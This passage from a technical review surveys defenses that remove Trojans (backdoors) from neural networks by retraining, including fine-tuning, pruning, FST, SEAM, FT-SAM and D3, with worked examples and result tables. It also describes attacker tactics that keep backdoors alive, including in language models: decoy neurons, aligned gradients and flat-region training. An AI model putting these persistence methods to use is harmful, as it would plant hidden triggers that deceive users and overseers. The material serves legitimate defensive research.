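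Sha and colleagues also used an unusually high poisoning rate of 10 percent, or 5,000 of the 50,000 images for CIFAR-10. That is 2,000 times the lowest rate that Reese and colleagues cite for a working attack. Sha and colleagues didn't show that the schedule would remove a Trojan planted with far fewer examples, and retraining can fail against such Trojans.

### Later tests

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) confirms that the learning rate matters, although it did not repeat Sha and colleagues' schedule. It examined a Llama language model with eight billion weights that contained several Trojans. Training the model to remove one Trojan also weakened the others, and the effect grew steadily with the learning rate. Unlike in blind retraining, the defender knew one of the triggers.

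*When the World Lies* (2026) tested clean fine-tuning on world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action. A control program can learn to act by practicing inside such a model. The researchers took one world model with a Trojan and one without, fine-tuned each at several learning rates, and then trained a new control program inside each fine-tuned model. The table shows the programs' total reward, where higher is better, when the researchers used all the clean data.

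| Learning rate | Trojaned model, no trigger | Trojaned model, with trigger | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 952.1 | 16.9 | 957.1 | 955.2 |
| 0.001 | 811.1 | 65.3 | 863.0 | 845.6 |
| 0.003 | 647.8 | 669.5 | 155.7 | 121.0 |

At the lowest learning rate, the control program from the Trojaned model worked well until the trigger appeared and then failed almost completely. At the highest rate, the trigger no longer made a difference, but the same fine-tuning ruined the clean model. With less data, the highest rate brought all four rewards down to about 60 or lower. The trigger had no effect there because the programs failed with or without it. Raising the learning rate can damage the useful task, so a defender has to check that the model still performs it. Sha and colleagues try to repair this damage by returning to a low rate.

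Fine-tuning without any special schedule has given very uneven results. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) reports a case in which fine-tuning on 5 percent of the clean data left attack success at 82.22 percent. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) trained 11 CIFAR-10 models with BackdoorBench, a public toolkit for testing attacks and defenses, using a visible patch as the trigger and a poisoning rate of 10 percent. Fine-tuning brought attack success to 5 percent or less in all 11.

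Xu and colleagues also applied the same fine-tuning to a counterpart of each model, trained the same way but with at most ten poisoned images, too few to create a working Trojan. The counterparts lost 0.13 percentage points of clean accuracy on average, while the Trojaned models lost 2.10. Retraining a clean network can therefore reduce its accuracy by much less than the two points that Liu and colleagues saw in 2017.

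But when Xu and colleagues used their own setup, with a slightly different network and a poisoning rate of 5 percent, fine-tuning removed the Trojan from only one of eight models. The attack still succeeded 37 percent of the time on average. The lower poisoning rate may not be the reason, because the two setups also differed in other ways.

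## Why clean data may leave a Trojan in place

Xu and colleagues' results may be uneven because clean training moves the weights that hold the Trojan in some networks but not in others. The update rule determines when those weights stay unchanged.

### One step of clean training

The Trojan has a loss of its own, $L_T$, which is the error on inputs with the trigger when the attacker's label counts as correct. When this loss is low, the Trojan works. A defender without the trigger can't compute $L_T$, but a short calculation shows how clean training affects it. One step changes the weights by $-\alpha\,\mathbf{g}_{\text{clean}}$, where $\mathbf{g}_{\text{clean}}$ is the gradient of the error on clean data. If the step is small, the Trojan's loss changes by about its own gradient $\mathbf{g}_T$ times the change in the weights:

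$$L_T(\mathbf{w}_{\text{new}}) - L_T(\mathbf{w}) \approx -\alpha\,\mathbf{g}_T \cdot \mathbf{g}_{\text{clean}}$$

The dot stands for the inner product: multiply the two gradients weight by weight and add up the results. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, use this formula to analyze why some Trojans survive fine-tuning. There are three cases:

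- **The gradients oppose each other.** The inner product is negative, so the Trojan's loss rises and the Trojan weakens.
- **The gradients agree.** The inner product is positive, so clean training strengthens the Trojan.
- **The clean gradient is close to zero on the weights that the Trojan uses.** The inner product is also close to zero, and the Trojan stays as it was.

The earlier single-weight example belongs to the first case. The clean task worked best at 1, the Trojan at 3, and the vendor's training ended at 1.2. There, the clean gradient is 0.2 and the Trojan's gradient is −1.8, so their product is −0.36. With a learning rate of 0.1, the formula predicts that the Trojan's loss will rise by 0.036. The exact calculation gives a rise from 1.620 to 1.656.

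When training on poisoned data settles, the gradients from the clean examples and the trigger examples cancel out, so they must either point in opposite directions, as in that example, or both be zero. The first step of retraining on the same clean data therefore either weakens the Trojan or does nothing. But the effect is proportional to the square of the clean gradient's size, which is usually small in a well-trained network. If that gradient is a tenth as large, the Trojan weakens a hundred times more slowly.

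This reasoning assumes that the attacker stopped after ordinary poisoned training. But an attacker can adjust the model further until the gradients are aligned, as Zhan and colleagues did with language models. *BadCLIP++* (2026) describes an attack on models trained on several kinds of data, such as images and text. It includes a similar analysis based on the angle between the gradients, and concludes that clean fine-tuning does not reduce attack success if the gradients are aligned and the learning rate is small enough.

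The formula describes only one small step. The gradients change as the weights move, so their agreement at the start doesn't determine what happens after thousands of steps.

### A neuron that ignores clean images

A small invented network shows how the clean gradient can be exactly zero. One of its inputs, $x_2$, is 0 on every clean image and 1 when the trigger is present. A neuron in the middle layer computes

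$$h = \text{ReLU}(2x_2 - 1)$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The neuron's output, multiplied by a weight of 5, goes into the score of the attacker's label. On a clean image the sum is −1, so the neuron outputs 0 and adds nothing to the score. With the trigger, the sum is 1 and the neuron adds 5 points to the attacker's label, which may be enough to make it win.

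Let $\delta$ be how much the error changes when the score of the attacker's label rises slightly, and let $s$ be the slope of the ReLU, which is 0 for a negative sum and 1 for a positive one. The gradients for the neuron's three numbers are:

| Number | Gradient | Value on a clean image |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing weight, 5 | $\delta \times h$ | $\delta \times 0 = 0$ |
| Incoming weight, 2 | $\delta \times 5 \times s \times x_2$ | $\delta \times 5 \times 0 \times 0 = 0$ |
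| Constant, −1 | $\delta \times 5 \times s$ | $\delta \times 5 \times 0 = 0$ |

All three are zero on every clean image, even one that the network gets badly wrong, so neither more clean images nor a higher learning rate would help. The large steps in Sha and colleagues' schedule would not change these three numbers, but the steps could still defeat the Trojan indirectly by changing other weights. For example, they could raise the correct label's score so far that 5 extra points no longer decide the outcome.

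Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step regardless of the data. With decay strength $\lambda$ and a gradient of zero, the update is

$$w_{\text{new}} = (1 - \alpha\lambda)\,w$$

With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0005, each step multiplies the weight by 0.999995. After 1,000 steps the weight has shrunk by 0.5 percent, so the outgoing weight has fallen from 5 to 4.975. Halving the original weight would take about 139,000 steps. A defender with 1,000 clean images who uses 128 of them per step would have to go through the whole set more than 17,000 times.

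Now suppose that the neuron also responds to an ordinary feature of the image, $x_1$:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2 - 1)$$

On a clean image with $x_1 = 2$, the neuron outputs 1. If the image belongs to another label but the network gives the attacker's label a probability of 20 percent, $\delta$ is 0.2 under the usual error function for classifiers. The gradient for the outgoing weight is then 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and one step at a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the weight from 5 to 4.998, which is 80 times the effect of weight decay. The same step lowers the constant from −1 to −1.01, which makes the neuron harder to activate. Only the incoming weight from the trigger stays the same, because $x_2$ is 0.

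If the image instead belongs to the attacker's label, and the network gives that label a probability of 80 percent, $\delta$ is −0.2. The same step raises the outgoing weight to 5.002 and strengthens the Trojan. So a Trojan that shares neurons with the clean task may weaken or grow stronger, depending on which clean images activate those neurons.

Training on poisoned data can produce a trigger detector without anyone designing one. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analyzed a single neuron that can respond to the square of one feature. When they trained all of the neuron's weights on poisoned data, the feature it learned had 60 to 95 percent of the greatest possible overlap with the trigger. The effect on clean accuracy was tiny and scaled with the square of the poisoned fraction. But the neuron also responds somewhat to clean inputs, so this theory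 doesn't show that its gradient on clean data would be zero.

### Dormant neurons in real networks

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) based this objection to retraining on experiments with Trojaned networks for recognizing faces and spoken digits. They found neurons that were dormant (their output was zero) on clean inputs but active when the trigger was present. Earlier researchers had found the same in a traffic sign network. Clean accuracy doesn't depend on these neurons, so fine-tuning on clean data doesn't need to change their weights.

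Their remedy is to remove such neurons before fine-tuning:

1. Run the network on clean inputs and record how active each neuron is on average.
2. Remove neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy falls below a chosen limit.
3. Fine-tune what remains on clean data, to recover the lost accuracy.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg pruned only the last convolutional layer, one of the layers that detect patterns in the input. Attack success stayed high at first and collapsed once they had removed between 68 and 82 percent of that layer's neurons. Clean accuracy was still close to its original level at that point. The defender can't see the collapse, so they use clean accuracy to decide when to stop pruning.

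The tests covered three Trojans. In the face recognition network, a particular pair of sunglasses made the network identify any wearer as one chosen person. In the speech network, a noise pattern made it classify each spoken digit as the next one up. In the traffic sign network, a Post-it note on a sign caused a wrong answer, but not a particular one.

They also designed an attack for a malicious vendor who expects the defender to prune the network. The vendor trains a clean network, removes its dormant neurons, trains the Trojan into the remaining ones, and then puts the removed neurons back as decoys. A defender who prunes this network removes the decoys first. In the face network, clean accuracy had fallen below 23 percent by the time pruning alone disabled the Trojan. The table shows the attack success of both versions of the Trojans.

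| Network and attack | Before | After fine-tuning | After pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, with decoys | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech, with decoys | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, with decoys | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

The traffic sign results fit the explanation well. Fine-tuning barely affected the ordinary Trojan but more than halved the success of the one with decoys, in which clean inputs activate the same neurons as the trigger. The results from the other two networks fit less well. Fine-tuning alone eliminated the ordinary Trojan in the face network, although that network's dormant neurons were clearly visible. In the speech network, the Trojan that shared its neurons with the clean task survived fine-tuning slightly better than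 the ordinary one.

One possible reason is that a neuron deep in a network gets its inputs from earlier layers. In the invented network, $x_2$ came straight from the image, so training couldn't change it. In a deep network, training on clean data can change the earlier layers until the trigger no longer activates the dormant neuron, even if that neuron's own weights stay the same.

Real networks also don't divide neatly into clean neurons and Trojan neurons. In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) looked at published measurements of how much the output of each filter (a unit of a convolutional layer) changes when the trigger is added to an image. Most filters' outputs changed at least a little, and the filters did not form two separate groups. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that pruning may not be the best strategy.

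Later tests of pruning followed by fine-tuning support their doubts. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2024) compared it with fine-tuning alone on seven CIFAR-10 Trojans from BackdoorBench, at a 10 percent poisoning rate. The defender had an amount of clean data equal to 5 percent of the original training set.

| Trigger | Before | After fine-tuning | After pruning and fine-tuning |
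|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 95.0% | 1.5% | 57.1% |
| Picture blended into the whole image | 99.9% | 96.1% | 99.3% |
| Slight bending of the image | 89.7% | 17.1% | 1.1% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 99.3% | 78.4% | 99.0% |
| Different patch for each image | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Wave pattern | 98.3% | 2.4% | 26.2% |
| Different faint pattern for each image | 97.9% | 74.8% | 83.5% |
| Average | 96.9% | 38.9% | 52.3% |

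Pruning before fine-tuning made the result worse for five of the seven Trojans. This was most surprising for the visible patch, because fine-tuning alone had almost eliminated that Trojan. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes a more recent Trojan that becomes active only after the model has unlearned certain camouflage examples. Once it was active, pruning did not clearly reduce its success until so many neurons had been removed that clean accuracy also dropped substantially.

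### Fewer poisoned examples can make a Trojan harder to remove

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, found that Trojans planted with fewer examples were harder to overwrite. They planted four kinds of Trojan in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with poisoning rates from 0.5 to 20 percent. They then fine-tuned each network on clean images amounting to 2 percent of the training data, choosing learning rates that kept clean accuracy at around 92 percent.

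At poisoning rates of 10 percent and above, ordinary fine-tuning worked against all four Trojans. Training only the classifier layer also worked, bringing attack success below 5 percent and lowering clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Both methods failed at lower rates, except that a Trojan planted by poisoning only images that already had the attacker's label could still be removed at a 5 percent poisoning rate. The table shows attack success at the two lowest rates, roughly 500 and 250 poisoned images.

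| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Before | After fine-tuning the whole network | After training only the classifier layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 1% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Visible patch | 0.5% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Blended picture | 1% | 98.1% | 82.4% | 99.0% |
| Blended picture | 0.5% | 92.5% | 76.0% | 93.7% |
| Different faint pattern for each image | 1% | 79.5% | 30.2% | 82.4% |
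| Different faint pattern for each image | 0.5% | 50.2% | 12.7% | 51.7% |
| Poisoned images with correct labels | 1% | 99.2% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Poisoned images with correct labels | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 89.9% | 74.4% | 90.9% |

Even the fall from 90 to 74 percent overstates how well fine-tuning worked. Much of it comes from the Trojan that uses a different faint pattern for each image, which hadn't worked very well to begin with. Without that Trojan, average attack success fell only from 98 to 92 percent. Training the classifier layer alone made the average slightly worse. Min and colleagues got the same overall result with two larger networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, and with a set of traffic signs.

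Min and colleagues explain the difference by the features that the classifier layer receives. They drew two-dimensional maps of the features for the blended trigger, placing images with similar features close together. At a poisoning rate of 10 percent, images with the trigger formed a separate cluster from clean images of the attacker's label. At 1 percent, the two groups were mixed together, and the researchers call such features tangled.

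In a second invented example, the extractor produces two features, and the classifier computes $v_1 \times$ (first feature) $+\ v_2 \times$ (second feature) and chooses the attacker's label if the result is positive. Clean images with the attacker's label have features (3, 0), and clean images with the other label have features (0, 3). The vendor's weights are $v_1 = 1$ and $v_2 = -0.5$. Further training on clean data makes the classifier more confident about both kinds of image and changes the weights to about $v_1 = 1.2$ and $v_2 = -1.0$.

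| Image | Features | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, attacker's label | (3, 0) | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Clean, other label | (0, 3) | −1.5 | −3.0 |
| Trigger, separate features | (3, 4) | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Trigger, tangled features | (3, 0.2) | 2.9 | 3.4 |

When images with the trigger have separate features from clean images of the attacker's label, clean training happens to move the classifier's boundary past the images with the trigger, and the Trojan stops working. When the features are tangled, the two groups are almost identical to the classifier, so training that makes it more confident about the clean images also makes it more confident about those with the trigger. To remove this Trojan, retraining would have to change the feature extractor so that it separates the two groups. In Min and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning the whole network did not change the features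 enough to do this.

This account and the one about dormant neurons can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg expect a Trojan to survive when it uses neurons of its own, while Min and colleagues expect it to survive when its features overlap with clean ones. Images with the trigger can form a separate cluster without using separate neurons. In the example, images with the trigger at (3, 4) form such a cluster, but both of their features are also active on clean images, so clean training changes the weights involved. A Trojan can therefore survive either because clean data doesn't affect its weights or because clean data helps to maintain them.

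Min and colleagues' result also helps explain why Sha and colleagues were so optimistic about fine-tuning in 2022. Sha and colleagues used a 10 percent poisoning rate in their attacks, which is in the range where Min and colleagues found Trojans easy to remove. But the attacker chooses the poisoning rate and already has a reason to keep it low, because fewer altered examples are harder to notice.

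The poisoning rate can't be the whole explanation. With 10 percent of the training data poisoned, Sha and colleagues' blended Trojan survived ordinary fine-tuning, and three Trojans in Wei and colleagues' tests kept most of their strength. At the same rate, Min and colleagues removed the blended and faint-pattern Trojans, which still succeeded 96 and 75 percent of the time, respectively, in Wei and colleagues' tests. Min's and Wei's groups used slightly different networks, different amounts of clean data and different fine-tuning settings, and nobody has established which of these differences matters.

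### The backdoor region

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg suspected in 2018 that an attacker could protect a Trojan by choosing the weights from which fine-tuning starts. Fine-tuning usually ends at nearby weights that give low error on clean data, and the Trojan may still work with those weights.

Wei and colleagues looked for such points by measuring what happens between the vendor's weights and the fine-tuned ones. They fine-tuned networks with four different Trojans on all the clean data available, so that a shortage of data could not be the cause of failure. They then moved the weights in a straight line:

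$$\mathbf{w}_t = \mathbf{w}_{\text{vendor}} + t\,(\mathbf{w}_{\text{tuned}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{vendor}})$$

The weights at $t = 0$ are the vendor's, those at $t = 1$ are the fine-tuned weights, and those at $t = 2$ have moved twice as far in the same direction. Between 0 and 1, the error on clean data fell steadily, but the Trojan's loss stayed low for every trigger except the visible patch. Wei and colleagues call the area where both are low the "backdoor region". Just past $t = 1$, the Trojan's loss rose sharply and attack success dropped, with little effect on clean performance.

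Fine-tuning had moved these networks in a useful direction but stopped too soon, because the defender's training measures only the clean error, which was already low. A defender who knew the trigger could instead minimize the clean loss minus the Trojan's loss, and training would keep changing the network until the Trojan failed.

The first-order formula can't describe this well when the Trojan's own gradient is close to zero. Wei and colleagues assume that it is exactly zero at the vendor's weights, because the attacker trained the Trojan to its lowest loss. The change in the loss then depends on how steeply it curves upward:

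$$L_T(\mathbf{w}_t) - L_T(\mathbf{w}_{\text{vendor}}) \approx \frac{t^2}{2}\,\mathbf{d}^{\top} H\,\mathbf{d}$$

Here $\mathbf{d}$ is the change that fine-tuning made to the weights, and $H$ is the table of second derivatives of the Trojan's loss, which describes its curvature in every direction. Because of the $t^2$, moving twice as far raises the loss about four times as much. If fine-tuning raised the Trojan's loss by 0.05, going twice as far would raise it by about 0.2.

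The effect of retraining on a Trojan depends on the direction in which the weights move as well as the distance. Wei and colleagues' inference that the Trojan's loss must grow with distance is too strong, because the loss can be flat in some directions around a minimum. Moving the weights in those directions leaves the Trojan intact. In the invented network with the neuron $h = \text{ReLU}(2x_2 - 1)$, clean training could move other weights a long way without changing the neuron's response to the trigger.

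An attacker can try to enlarge the region by training the Trojan so that its loss stays low when the weights change. Wei and colleagues tested this with a method that looks for weights surrounded by others that work almost equally well. They applied it at three strengths to networks with the visible patch, and after fine-tuning on clean data the attack still succeeded 26, 33 and 71 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for the ordinary version. Fine-tuning easily removes the visible-patch Trojan at high poisoning rates, but the attacker could undo most of that benefit without making the trigger less conspicuous. The method did not help the blended Trojan, which kept between 72 and 83 percent success, compared with 96 percent for its ordinary version.

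## Retraining methods that force larger changes

Retraining on clean data alone often leaves the weights too close to the vendor's to remove a Trojan. Since 2022, several groups have added a step that moves the weights further, and their methods are still blind.

### A new classifier layer

Min and colleagues had traced the failure of fine-tuning at low poisoning rates to tangled features. To change those features, they replaced the classifier layer's weights with random ones. The network then misclassifies most clean images, so the error and the gradients that reach the feature extractor are large again.

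The first two versions tested were simple. In FT-init, the defender trains the new random layer and the extractor together. In FE-tuning, the defender freezes the random layer and trains only the extractor, which has to learn features that suit the frozen layer. The table gives averages for the eight CIFAR-10 networks with poisoning rates of 0.5 and 1 percent, on which ordinary fine-tuning had done badly.

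| Method | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 74.4% | 92.6% |
| FT-init | 52.6% | 93.6% |
| FE-tuning | 15.1% | 91.8% |

FT-init helped only partly, probably because the new layer can adapt to the old features without the extractor changing much. FE-tuning prevents this adaptation and worked much better. But the finished network keeps a random classifier layer and lost 2.9 percentage points of clean accuracy. One Trojan, planted with correctly labeled images at a poisoning rate of 1 percent, still succeeded 65 percent of the time.

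Feature Shift Tuning, or FST, is Min and colleagues' attempt to get the benefit of FE-tuning without its cost. It trains both parts of the network but penalizes the new classifier layer for resembling the old one:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\mathbf{w}} \; L_{\text{clean}}(\theta, \mathbf{w}) + \beta\,(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{w}_{\text{old}}) \quad \text{with} \quad \|\mathbf{w}\| = \|\mathbf{w}_{\text{old}}\|$$

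Here $\theta$ stands for the extractor's weights, $\mathbf{w}$ for the new classifier weights and $\mathbf{w}_{\text{old}}$ for the vendor's. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The procedure is short:

1. Fill the classifier layer with random weights.
2. Take a batch of clean images and compute the gradients of the whole expression.
3. Update both parts of the network.
4. Rescale the classifier weights to the length that the vendor's had.
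5. Repeat from step 2 for about ten epochs.

The penalty's gradient is $\beta\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{old}}$, so every update subtracts a small multiple of the vendor's classifier weights from the new ones, even when this doesn't reduce the loss on clean data. Without step 4, training could keep lowering the penalty forever by making $\mathbf{w}$ longer in the direction opposite to $\mathbf{w}_{\text{old}}$.

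The invented classifier with tangled features shows how this changes the extractor. Its old weights were (1, −0.5). The penalty is lowest at the opposite weights, (−1, 0.5), but with those weights a clean image with features (3, 0) and the attacker's label gets a result of −3, which is the wrong label. For the clean images to be classified correctly again, the extractor has to give them new features, such as (0, 3). The clean data doesn't require the features of images with the trigger to change in the same way. They still might, but in Min and colleagues' maps of the features for the blended trigger, the two groups are clearly separate after FST.

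With 1,000 clean images, FST cut average attack success on CIFAR-10 from 87.8 to 0.5 percent across 19 networks Trojaned at poisoning rates between 0.3 and 5 percent. Clean accuracy fell from 94.1 to 93.1 percent. One of the 19 Trojans came from an attack designed to keep the features tangled, and its success fell from 83 to 1.4 percent. Even with 50 clean images, overall attack success stayed below 2 percent in the cases Min and colleagues tried.

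Accuracy can drop much more in other cases. On a traffic sign network with a visible patch trigger, it dropped from 98.9 to 94.1 percent. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, it dropped from 85.2 to 79.7 percent on average.

The defender also has to choose $\beta$ without seeing the attack success rate. Min and colleagues used 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and 0.001 for Tiny ImageNet. Dunnett and colleagues object that the penalty does not adjust for the size of the classifier layer, which varies between network designs. The defender also needs to know where the classifier begins. VGG19's classifier has more than one layer, and FST failed when Min and colleagues applied it only to the last one.

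### Training on wrong labels first

Zhu and colleagues make the error large by changing the labels instead of the network. Their method, Selective Amnesia or SEAM, destroys the network's skills and then teaches it the useful ones again:

1. Set aside two separate clean sets, a tiny one for forgetting (0.1 percent of the size of the training data, or 50 images for CIFAR-10) and a larger one for recovery (usually 10 percent).
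2. Give each image in the forgetting set a randomly chosen wrong label, and train for one epoch.
3. Test the network on the same images with their correct labels. If accuracy is still above a threshold, draw new wrong labels and train again.
4. Train on the recovery set with correct labels until accuracy reaches 97 percent of what it was originally, or for at most 100 epochs.

The threshold in step 3 is 2 divided by the number of labels, or 60 percent if that is smaller. With ten labels, forgetting stops when accuracy falls below 20 percent, twice the accuracy of random guessing. Both stopping rules depend only on clean accuracy, so a defender can apply them without knowing the trigger.

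Zhu and colleagues support SEAM with a mathematical argument that random wrong labels cause the most forgetting possible. It treats the network as a linear function of its weights near their current values $\mathbf{w}_0$:

$$f(x, \mathbf{w}) \approx f(x, \mathbf{w}_0) + \phi(x) \cdot (\mathbf{w} - \mathbf{w}_0)$$

The vector $\phi(x)$ gives, for each weight, how much the output for input $x$ would change if that weight moved slightly. Researchers call this approximation the neural tangent kernel. If the defender trains on images $X$ with labels $\mathbf{y}$, the output for any other input $x$ changes by about

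$$\phi(x)\,\phi(X)^{\top}\left[\phi(X)\,\phi(X)^{\top} + \lambda I\right]^{-1}\big(\mathbf{y} - f(X, \mathbf{w}_0)\big)$$

The first part, $\phi(x)\,\phi(X)^{\top}$, measures how similar $x$ is to the training images. The bracket corrects for how similar those images are to each other, and $\lambda$ is a constant that limits the change. The last part is the residual, the gap between the labels and the network's current answers, and is the only part where the labels appear.

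Suppose a network with three labels gives an image the probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. If the defender trains with the correct label, (1, 0, 0), the squared length of the residual is 0.0006. With the wrong label (0, 1, 0), it is 1.94, more than 3,000 times as large. The small residual explains why correct labels cause so little forgetting in a network that already knows them.

Zhu and colleagues go further and conclude that random wrong labels maximize forgetting on every input, including those with the trigger. This doesn't follow from the size of the residuals alone, because the contributions of different images can cancel. For example, if the output for a trigger image changes by the average of two training images' residuals, then residuals of 1 and −1 leave it unchanged. Residuals of 1 and 0 change it by 0.5, even though they are smaller overall.

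The formula also assumes that the weights move only slightly, though SEAM is meant to move them a lot. The forgetting images must have something in common with the trigger images. For the invented neuron that ignores clean images, every gradient was $\delta$ multiplied by zero, so it stays zero even when wrong labels make $\delta$ large. SEAM can therefore disable that Trojan only by changing other weights. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that an attacker can defeat SEAM by keeping the Trojan in a separate network that the trigger switches on, though they expect the unusual design to expose the attacker.

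In practice, training on wrong labels disrupts Trojans. Zhu and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 network that contained a Trojan and trained it for one epoch on 1,000 clean images, varying the number with wrong labels from 100 to all 1,000. As that number rose, clean accuracy and attack success both fell to almost zero, and attack success fell slightly faster.

Recovery then has to restore accuracy on clean images without restoring the Trojan. By the same formula, training on clean images mostly changes the outputs for similar inputs. Zhu and colleagues argue that trigger images are too different from clean ones for the Trojan to return. This is doubtful when the features of the two are tangled, and SEAM did leave more of the Trojan behind in that case. SEAM left attack success at about 22 percent against an attack designed to tangle them. FST reduced attack success to 1.4 percent against the same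 kind of attack, but the two tests used different networks and amounts of data.

SEAM did better on Trojans that weren't designed to resist it. On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues tested it against two Trojans on each of four network designs. One Trojan is triggered by a reflection in the image, and the other uses a small trigger-recognizing network that the attacker merges into the main one. Average attack success fell from 100 to 2.3 percent, and clean accuracy fell by 0.9 points.

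Another comparison isolates the effect of the forgetting stage. Zhu and colleagues score defenses by fidelity, which is clean accuracy minus attack success, both measured after the defense, divided by the original clean accuracy. On a CIFAR-10 network with the merged-in Trojan, continued training on clean data equal to 10 percent of the training set scored 40 percent. SEAM scored 96 percent, and 85 percent when the recovery set was only as large as the forgetting set.

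Some Trojans arise without an attacker, when a network learns a misleading shortcut from its training data. Compared with Trojans inserted by an attacker, SEAM weakened these much less. It reduced their success rates in four networks from between 72 and 85 percent to between 43 and 60 percent. The rates fell further, to between 29 and 34 percent, when the recovery images came from outside the original training data, possibly because recovery with the original images had taught the network the same shortcuts again.

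The recovery set must also be clean. One trigger image among 5,000 lowered average fidelity from 98 to 95 percent, and 50 lowered it to 65 percent. The company with the face recognition network would therefore have to be sure that its staff records contained no photographs of the spy labeled as an employee.

### Shifting the weights before each step

FT-SAM, the method in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, leaves both the labels and the classifier layer alone. It asks for weights that give a low clean error even after someone disturbs them:

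$$\min_{\mathbf{w}} \; \max_{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}} \; L_{\text{clean}}(\mathbf{w} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon})$$

At each training step, the defender temporarily shifts the weights by $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, in a direction that raises the clean error. The defender then computes the gradient at the shifted weights, returns to the original ones and applies that gradient there. The shift is

$$\boldsymbol{\epsilon} = \rho\,\frac{T^2\,\mathbf{g}}{\|T\,\mathbf{g}\|}$$

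where $\mathbf{g}$ is the ordinary clean gradient, $T$ multiplies each entry by the size of the corresponding weight, and $\rho$ sets how far the shift goes. Because of the division, a tiny gradient produces just as large a shift as a big one. So the method still moves a network whose clean error is nearly zero, where ordinary fine-tuning would stall.

The factor $T^2$ makes large weights shift the most. If two weights have the same gradient and one is four times as large, it shifts 16 times as far. This choice is based on the observation that, across ten different Trojans, the neurons that reacted most strongly to the trigger also tended to have the largest weights. FT-SAM shrank those neurons' weights more than the others, while ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed them. A weight whose clean gradient is exactly zero still does not shift.

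Using clean data equal to 5 percent of the training set, FT-SAM reduced the average attack success rate of ten CIFAR-10 Trojans from 95.7 to 2.5 percent, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 38.8 percent. On Tiny ImageNet, FT-SAM reduced attack success to 1.2 percent but lowered clean accuracy from 56.4 to 52.2 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning kept clean accuracy at 55.8 percent.

FT-SAM searches for a region where the clean error stays low when the weights move. An attacker can exploit this by placing the network in such a region beforehand. Wei and colleagues tested this strategy with the attack described in the previous section. At the strongest setting, the visible-patch Trojan still succeeded 55 percent of the time after FT-SAM, and the blended-picture Trojan succeeded 92 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

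### Moving as far as the clean error allows

Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved networks in a useful direction but not far enough. In their remedy, distance-driven detoxification (D3), the defender moves the weights as far as possible from the vendor's while keeping the network accurate on clean data.

Doing this with every weight would make the network overfit, meaning that it would memorize the defender's small clean set and do badly on new images. Wei and colleagues therefore measure distance only in the linear layers, which in an image classifier of this kind means the classifier layer. With their settings, training minimizes

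$$-\|\mathbf{w} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{old}}\| + 10 \times \max(0,\; L_{\text{clean}} - 0.1)$$

and again keeps the length of $\mathbf{w}$ fixed. A clean loss of 0.1 on an image corresponds to about 90 percent confidence in the correct label. Below that level, the second term is zero and only distance counts.

D3 has more in common with FST than the two descriptions suggest. For weights of fixed length,

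$$\|\mathbf{w} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{old}}\|^2 = 2\|\mathbf{w}_{\text{old}}\|^2 - 2\,(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{w}_{\text{old}})$$

so the greatest distance comes with the smallest inner product, which is the quantity that FST penalizes. The main differences are that FST starts from a random classifier layer and never stops trying to lower the clean error. Their good results therefore support one idea more than two separate ones.

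D3's results are among the best of the methods here. With 5 percent clean data and a poisoning rate of 10 percent, it cut the success rates of CIFAR-10 Trojans to between 0.04 and 1.3 percent, whether the trigger was a visible patch, a blended picture, image bending, a low-frequency pattern or a different patch for each image. It worked about as well on the three Trojans that Wei and colleagues planted at a 1 percent poisoning rate. It also reduced the success rate of the attack that defeated FT-SAM to at most 2.7 percent.

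Wei and colleagues also replaced the clean photographs with 2,500 artificial ones from an image generator. Attack success was at most 1.1 percent for three Trojans, and clean accuracy was between 90 and 93 percent. This could help a defender who has no clean photographs but has a suitable generator they trust.

D3's weakness is its sensitivity to settings. Wei and colleagues raised the multiplier from 10 to 40, which puts more weight on clean accuracy. Average clean accuracy across three Trojans rose from 92.1 to 92.5 percent, but the blended Trojan's success rate rose from 0.2 to 23.4 percent. A defender who chose between these settings by clean accuracy would therefore pick 40, even though it defends less well against the blended Trojan.

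### A fixed symmetric layer

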